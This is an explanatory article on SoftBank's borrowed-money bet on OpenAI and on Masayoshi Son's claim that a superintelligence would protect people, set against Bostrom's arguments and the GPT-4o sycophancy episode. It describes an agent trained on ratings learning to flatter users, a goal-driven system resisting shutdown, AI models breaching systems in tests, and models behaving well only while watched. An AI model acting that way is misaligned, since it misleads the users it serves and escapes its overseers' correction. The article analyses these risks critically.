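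SoftBank first raised the money by selling T-Mobile shares and its remaining stake in Nvidia, which brought in about $5.8 billion, according to eWEEK's *SoftBank Completes $40B OpenAI Deal After Months of Buildup*. It then arranged a temporary $40 billion loan facility, described in SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), and later replaced it with longer-term debt. In September 2026, about 20 banks provided a two-year, $11.87 billion loan, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026).

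The same month, SoftBank sold $11.1 billion of high-yield (junk) bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. It was the largest such sale by any company, according to Gulf Times' *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026). The dollar bonds pay between 8.625% and 9.75%, compared with 2.125% to 5.25% on a similar issue in June 2021. Interest on the new dollar bonds alone comes to about $940 million a year, while a stake in a private company brings in no cash until SoftBank sells it or borrows against it.

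Alex Clavel, who runs the SoftBank subsidiary that manages the Vision Funds, defended the cost to Reuters. He said that SoftBank borrowed because it did not want to sell assets it expected to keep rising, and that 9.75% was "still very reasonable" given how much OpenAI had already gained. *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026) reported that SoftBank had a large paper gain at the end of September, when it valued the $54.6 billion it had invested by then at $99.6 billion. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, thought Son had gone from spreading his chips over a roulette table to betting on "red or black". Mark Chapman of the research firm CreditSights calculated that Arm and OpenAI made up three-quarters of SoftBank's asset value.

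Singh's own worry was that the parts of the bet depend on one another. OpenAI is SoftBank's largest new investment and also the tenant for data centres that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building, including a vast campus in Ohio on a 20-year lease. SoftBank has a further $10 billion loan with terms linked to the value of its OpenAI shares. If that value drops far enough, SoftBank must put up more cash or repay early. If OpenAI got into trouble, SoftBank could therefore lose its paper gains and its tenant just as the lenders were asking for money.

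So by 2026 Son had staked the company, partly with borrowed money. Bondholders will share the losses with shareholders if the bet fails badly enough, but if it succeeds they will earn only their interest and shareholders will keep the rest of the gains.

### "Blasphemy against AI"

At the shareholders' meeting on 24 June 2026, Son said, "I think it's blasphemy against AI if you say it's a bubble," and added that the technology was only at its beginning, according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). He compared SoftBank to a goose that lays golden eggs and complained that the market valued it at about 37 trillion yen when its assets were worth about 74 trillion. Jiji Press's *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026) reported that he promised to stay for another 10 to 15 years and to raise net asset value 14-fold,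 to 1,000 trillion yen, within 16 years. That would require growth of about 18% a year.

His answer missed the point of the criticism. People who speak of a bubble are talking about prices, and a technology can be overpriced even at its beginning. The internet was at its beginning in 2000, and it went on to change commerce about as much as its admirers had predicted. Yet shares in SoftBank, Son's own company, lost more than 90% of their value when the dot-com boom collapsed, and they took about two decades to return to their peak.

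The shares had reached a record of 8,632 yen that June. In November SoftBank reported a loss of 1.1 trillion yen for July to September, which Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026) attributed to interest and administrative costs, among other things. Another cause was a 597 billion yen loss, reported in Jiji Press's *(Update) SoftBank Group Logs 768-B.-Yen Net Loss for April-Sept* (2026), after SoftBank revised its plans to buy power equipment for American data centres. Its debt had risen from 8.4% of the value of its holdings in March 2024 to about 20%, according to the Chinese business commentary 华商韬略's *孙正义，又悬了* (2026).

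On 18 November Son said at a forum in Tokyo that he regretted not investing in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Anthropic listed its shares the next day, and its market value passed OpenAI's. On 20 November SoftBank's shares fell 14.48%, their worst day since 2024 (International Business Times, *SoftBank Loses 14.5% In Worst Day Since 2024*, 2026). By 25 November they were down to 2,692 yen, 69% below their June record, in a wider sell-off of AI shares described in Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026). Schlegel's *OpenAI-Schock* (2026) reported that they dropped sharply again on 4 December after news of weak revenue at OpenAI. Revenue was running about 20% below OpenAI's own plan, according to *Softbank-Aktie* (2026), an item on a German financial news site.

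### What the bet depends on

The size of the bet is good evidence that Son believes his forecast. He would not have borrowed at 9.75% to buy more of OpenAI if he had only wanted to talk up Arm's share price. But the main doubt about him has always been how reliable his judgment is. He was sincere about WeWork too, and put $16 billion into it. How much weight his confidence deserves depends on his record, and he has had a few huge successes but has often been wrong. That is a fine record for a venture investor, because one Alibaba pays for many failures, but a poor qualification for forecasting a single event by a given date, where an earlier success cannot make up for a miss.

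SoftBank is betting on particular companies as well as on the forecast. ASI could arrive on schedule from Anthropic or a Chinese laboratory while OpenAI's shareholders lose most of their money. In a milder example, AI solved more of the best-known problems in mathematics in the past six months than in the previous three decades, while SoftBank's shares fell by more than two-thirds.

SoftBank could also do well even if Son's forecast is wrong. Dan Baker, an analyst at Morningstar, told Reuters that investors were pricing in AI taking over "a big chunk" of the work that human brains do now, and that if this happened, SoftBank's investments would probably be very successful. AI at roughly the level of a good office worker would be enough for that. SoftBank's 9.75% bonds fall due in 2034, when the ten years Son gave in his Tokyo keynote end, and the company could repay them in full even if no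 one has built a superintelligence by then.

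## Whether a superintelligence would protect people

A shareholder at the June 2024 meeting asked Son whether ASI could one day rid the world of war, and he said yes. He added that many people worried AGI or ASI would wipe out humanity, but he thought the opposite was true. He was more afraid of a few unusual people holding nuclear weapons, and said an ASI would be far cleverer than they were. He expected it to use its intelligence for the happiness of people and the harmony of the planet, and to find many ways of protecting people from harm, according to SoftBank Group's transcript.

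Son's reasons were partly personal. His father had died of cancer the year before, and his mother had suffered a stroke. Son told the shareholders that he had wept every day, and that an intelligence 10,000 times greater than ours might have spared him that despair. He thought AGI would not be enough because it would only replace people. He hoped that ASI would also deal with road accidents, earthquakes, pandemics, an approaching meteor and even the next ice age. He had raised some of these hopes in a June 2023 presentation. Fortune (2023) described slides that showed a car crash, a fire and police tape as problems for AI to solve, and one titled "Society without stoppage from natural disasters."

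All this is a reason to want an ASI, but it is not evidence that one would be safe. Son also underrated what people can do without an ASI. The American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, thanks to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Technology that can prevent a disaster can often cause one too. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. An ASI that could take nuclear weapons from the people who hold them would be stronger than any government, so everybody's safety would depend on its goals.

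### Neurons, emotions and compassion

When another shareholder asked whether an ASI could have aspirations of its own, Son said he thought so. In his view, people believe computers cannot have feelings only because they still look down on computers. He said that dogs and cats have emotions, which arise as neurons connect and disconnect. An ASI would have far more neurons, so he could not see how it would lack emotion or consciousness. He thought something like emotion was already emerging in GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, and said Altman had a similar impression. He expected these emotions to deepen as models improved and eventually develop into aspiration and compassion.

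The last step of Son's argument is the weakest, because emotions include anger, fear and jealousy. A dog that loves its owner may still bite the postman, and the people with nuclear weapons whom Son fears have emotions and about as many neurons as anyone else. GPT-4o's warmth was also poor evidence that it had feelings, because it had learned from an enormous amount of human language, much of it emotional, and would produce emotional sentences whether or not it felt anything. Nobody knows whether a machine can have feelings, but the answer would not settle whether it is safe, since a machine could treat people well without feelings or badly with deep ones.

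Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, also expected machines to become much more intelligent than people, but he was more pessimistic about the outcome. "How do we survive that?" he asked in a 2023 interview that Fortune (2023) quoted. In 2025, Hinton suggested that developers should give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. This sounds close to Son's idea of compassion, but Son expected compassion to develop as the models grew, while Hinton thought developers would have to build the instinct in and did not know how they could do it.

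### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main argument against Son's view in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. This skill helps a system reach its goal but does not determine what the goal is. If programmers reversed a chess program's scoring, for example, it would try to lose. It would need great skill to force an unwilling opponent to checkmate it, and more calculation would not make it prefer winning. Bostrom concluded that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could want only to calculate more decimal places of pi. If he is right, nobody can infer that an ASI would be kind just because it is intelligent.

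He also argued that a system could be dangerous without any ill will. Whatever its goal, a system is usually more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and acquires more resources. A machine built to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them if it used every computer in the world and stopped people from turning it off.

Some philosophers reply that a fully rational mind would recognise what is right and act on it. Bostrom answered that a system could be excellent at planning, and just as powerful, without being rational in that fuller sense. A more practical objection is that developers train models on human writing and then on examples of good conduct, rather than picking goals at random, and the resulting chatbots are mostly helpful. This is compatible with Bostrom's argument, which concerns what is possible, not what is likely. But his argument does imply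 that kindness in an ASI would have to come from how people build and train it, rather than from adding more neurons.

### Happiness as a reward

Son came closer to this view in his October 2024 keynote, where he described people choosing the agents' goal. Bloomberg quoted him as saying that "we can design" agents "whose greatest reward is your happiness".

In machine learning, though, a reward is a score that a system is trained to maximise, and nobody can measure a person's happiness directly. Developers have to use something they can record, such as star ratings, smiles on camera or how often the user comes back.

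Suppose an agent advises people on their business ideas, and each user rates its answer from one to five stars. Of 100 users, 40 have a good idea and 60 a bad one. If the agent is honest, the 40 give it five stars and the disappointed 60 give it two, for an average of 3.2. If it praises every idea, the 40 still give it five, but the 60 give it about four on average, because a few of them recognize the flattery. That raises the overall average to 4.4. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so the agent learns to praise bad ideas, although none of its developers wanted it to. Some of the 60 will lose their savings, but the ratings won't reflect this because the losses come months later.

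Asking for the ratings a year later would help somewhat, but a user still can't know how things would have gone with different advice, and an agent that talks to her every day can influence how she remembers it. A more capable agent could make the problem worse by noticing which users distrust praise and adding some mild criticism for them. The 60 might then give it nearly five stars for advice that is just as bad.

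OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model in which Son had seen budding emotions. The company released an update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its test scores were good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

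This was a mild case, because users noticed within days and OpenAI still had the old version. It still shows that ratings can mislead a company about its own product. If the flattery had been subtler, the ratings would have looked even better and fewer people would have complained.

### Understanding and motivation

Son's best reply, which has some merit, is that a more capable agent would know the difference between pleasing people and making them happy. In an old thought experiment, a machine told to eliminate cancer kills everyone who has it. No leading chatbot would now misunderstand the request like this, because these models have learned from human writing what people usually mean. Developers can use that knowledge in training, for example by having one model grade another's answers against written principles, and rely less on whether users enjoyed the answers.

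An agent can understand what people want without being motivated by it. A fraudster who preys on lonely pensioners uses his understanding of their wishes to take their money. A flatterer also has to know what the listener longs to hear, and a chatbot can explain why flattery harms people and then flatter the user who asked. A more capable agent will better understand both what makes its user happy and what earns a five-star rating. Which of the two guides its behaviour depends on its training.

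### "Super dangerous"

Son sounded more worried two years after the keynote. In Kyoto on 4 October 2026, he said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous". He added, "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human," and called on countries to build trust so they could control the threat. Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic, according to Constantin (2026) in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*.

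Son had acknowledged before that AI needs care. Asia Business Outlook lists responsible development among the themes of a talk he gave at an investment conference in Riyadh, and SoftBank's own video for the June 2024 meeting ranked "responsible AI" as a top sustainability issue. 卜's *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”* reports that in Kyoto he still forecast that AI and machines that can learn would account for at least 20% of the world's GDP, or $46 trillion, by 2040, as he had before.

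His call for cooperation is hard to reconcile with what he had said that June, when he announced a plan for French data centres beside President Emmanuel Macron. "US is going fast. China is going fast," he said, and Europe, Japan and the rest of Asia had no choice but to go fast too, as a matter of national security (full quotation in CEOInterviews' *Masayoshi Son on AI impact*). Countries could race to build data centres and still agree on safety rules, but governments that see falling behind as a threat to national security will find it hard to trust their rivals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was at the Kyoto event to launch an international agreement, but that 17-country declaration was on using AI to speed up research.

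### Rules of the road

In the Blackstone podcast released the same month, the host, Christine Anderson, told Son that OpenAI itself had said the industry had not solved monitoring and alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep expanding at full speed. Son, whose company would gain from faster development, said he did not favour slowing down, because technical progress was itself the solution. 华尔街见闻 reported that he compared AI with the car, saying that drivers learned to stop at red lights, keep to one side of the road and not drink before driving. He said AI needs similar rules and manners, as well as better technology to defend against cyberattacks.

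Son is right that some safety work depends on progress in AI. Researchers need capable models to study how capable models go wrong, and AI can find and repair weaknesses in software before criminals exploit them. That doesn't justify speeding up everything, because people become safer only if defences improve faster than the dangers grow.

The car is also an awkward example because countries worked out their traffic rules over decades, mostly in response to deaths, and road crashes still kill more than a million people a year. Societies could learn this way because each crash harmed only a few people, and everyone else could then improve the rules. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major model releases, argued in *The Atlantic* after resigning from the company that the time for trial and error was over. *孙正义突然警告* (2026), in the Chinese news digest 报刊文摘, summarised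 his warning that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing them afterwards was no longer adequate for the scale of the risks.

Son's own dates strengthen Robinson's point, because if ASI arrives by June 2028, as he predicted in 2026, governments have about a year and a half to write the rules. A remark from the podcast that the change will be gradual, which would leave more time, sounds more like Stephen Schwarzman, Blackstone's chairman, who spoke after the interview, than like Son. 华尔街见闻 attributes it to Schwarzman, although nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), an English summary of the podcast, attributes it to Son.

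### Wrong hands and wrong goals

Son's Kyoto warning was a smaller change than it seemed. In 2024 he already feared what a few dangerous people might do with nuclear weapons, and he now also fears that they might get hold of superintelligence. 卜 and Organiser's *Soft Bank's Masayoshi Son flags AI risks; Urges global cooperation* (2026) both say he considers powerful AI models a greater threat than human conflict. That would reverse his earlier ranking, but neither quotes him directly on it.

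Son's warning that ASI becomes dangerous in the wrong hands partly undermines his earlier reassurance to shareholders that it would protect people out of its own wisdom and compassion. An ASI like that would refuse to work for a tyrant, so the warning only makes sense if the ASI does what its owner tells it.

Governments can reduce people's misuse of AI by guarding data centres, controlling who may use the strongest models and agreeing not to attack one another with them. These measures do little about a separate danger, a model that has learned the wrong goal and can do harm even when its owner means well. Bloomberg reported Son's warning alongside recent security breaches by AI models. Some of these models had entered real companies' systems during tests, without a criminal directing them.

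Son came closest to addressing this second danger in the podcast. He said that developers must teach agents that cyberattacks and other misconduct are wrong, and that a powerful agent must also be good-hearted. This position is more defensible than his June 2024 one because he now treats good character as something people have to put into the machine. He still linked goodness with intelligence, saying that an agent taught this way would become more intelligent and would not do foolish or immoral things. He also expected AI to be happier if people were happier. Neither account of the interview includes a way to check whether an agent has learned this or only behaves well while its developers are watching. Robinson questioned whether existing safety tests can detect the difference.
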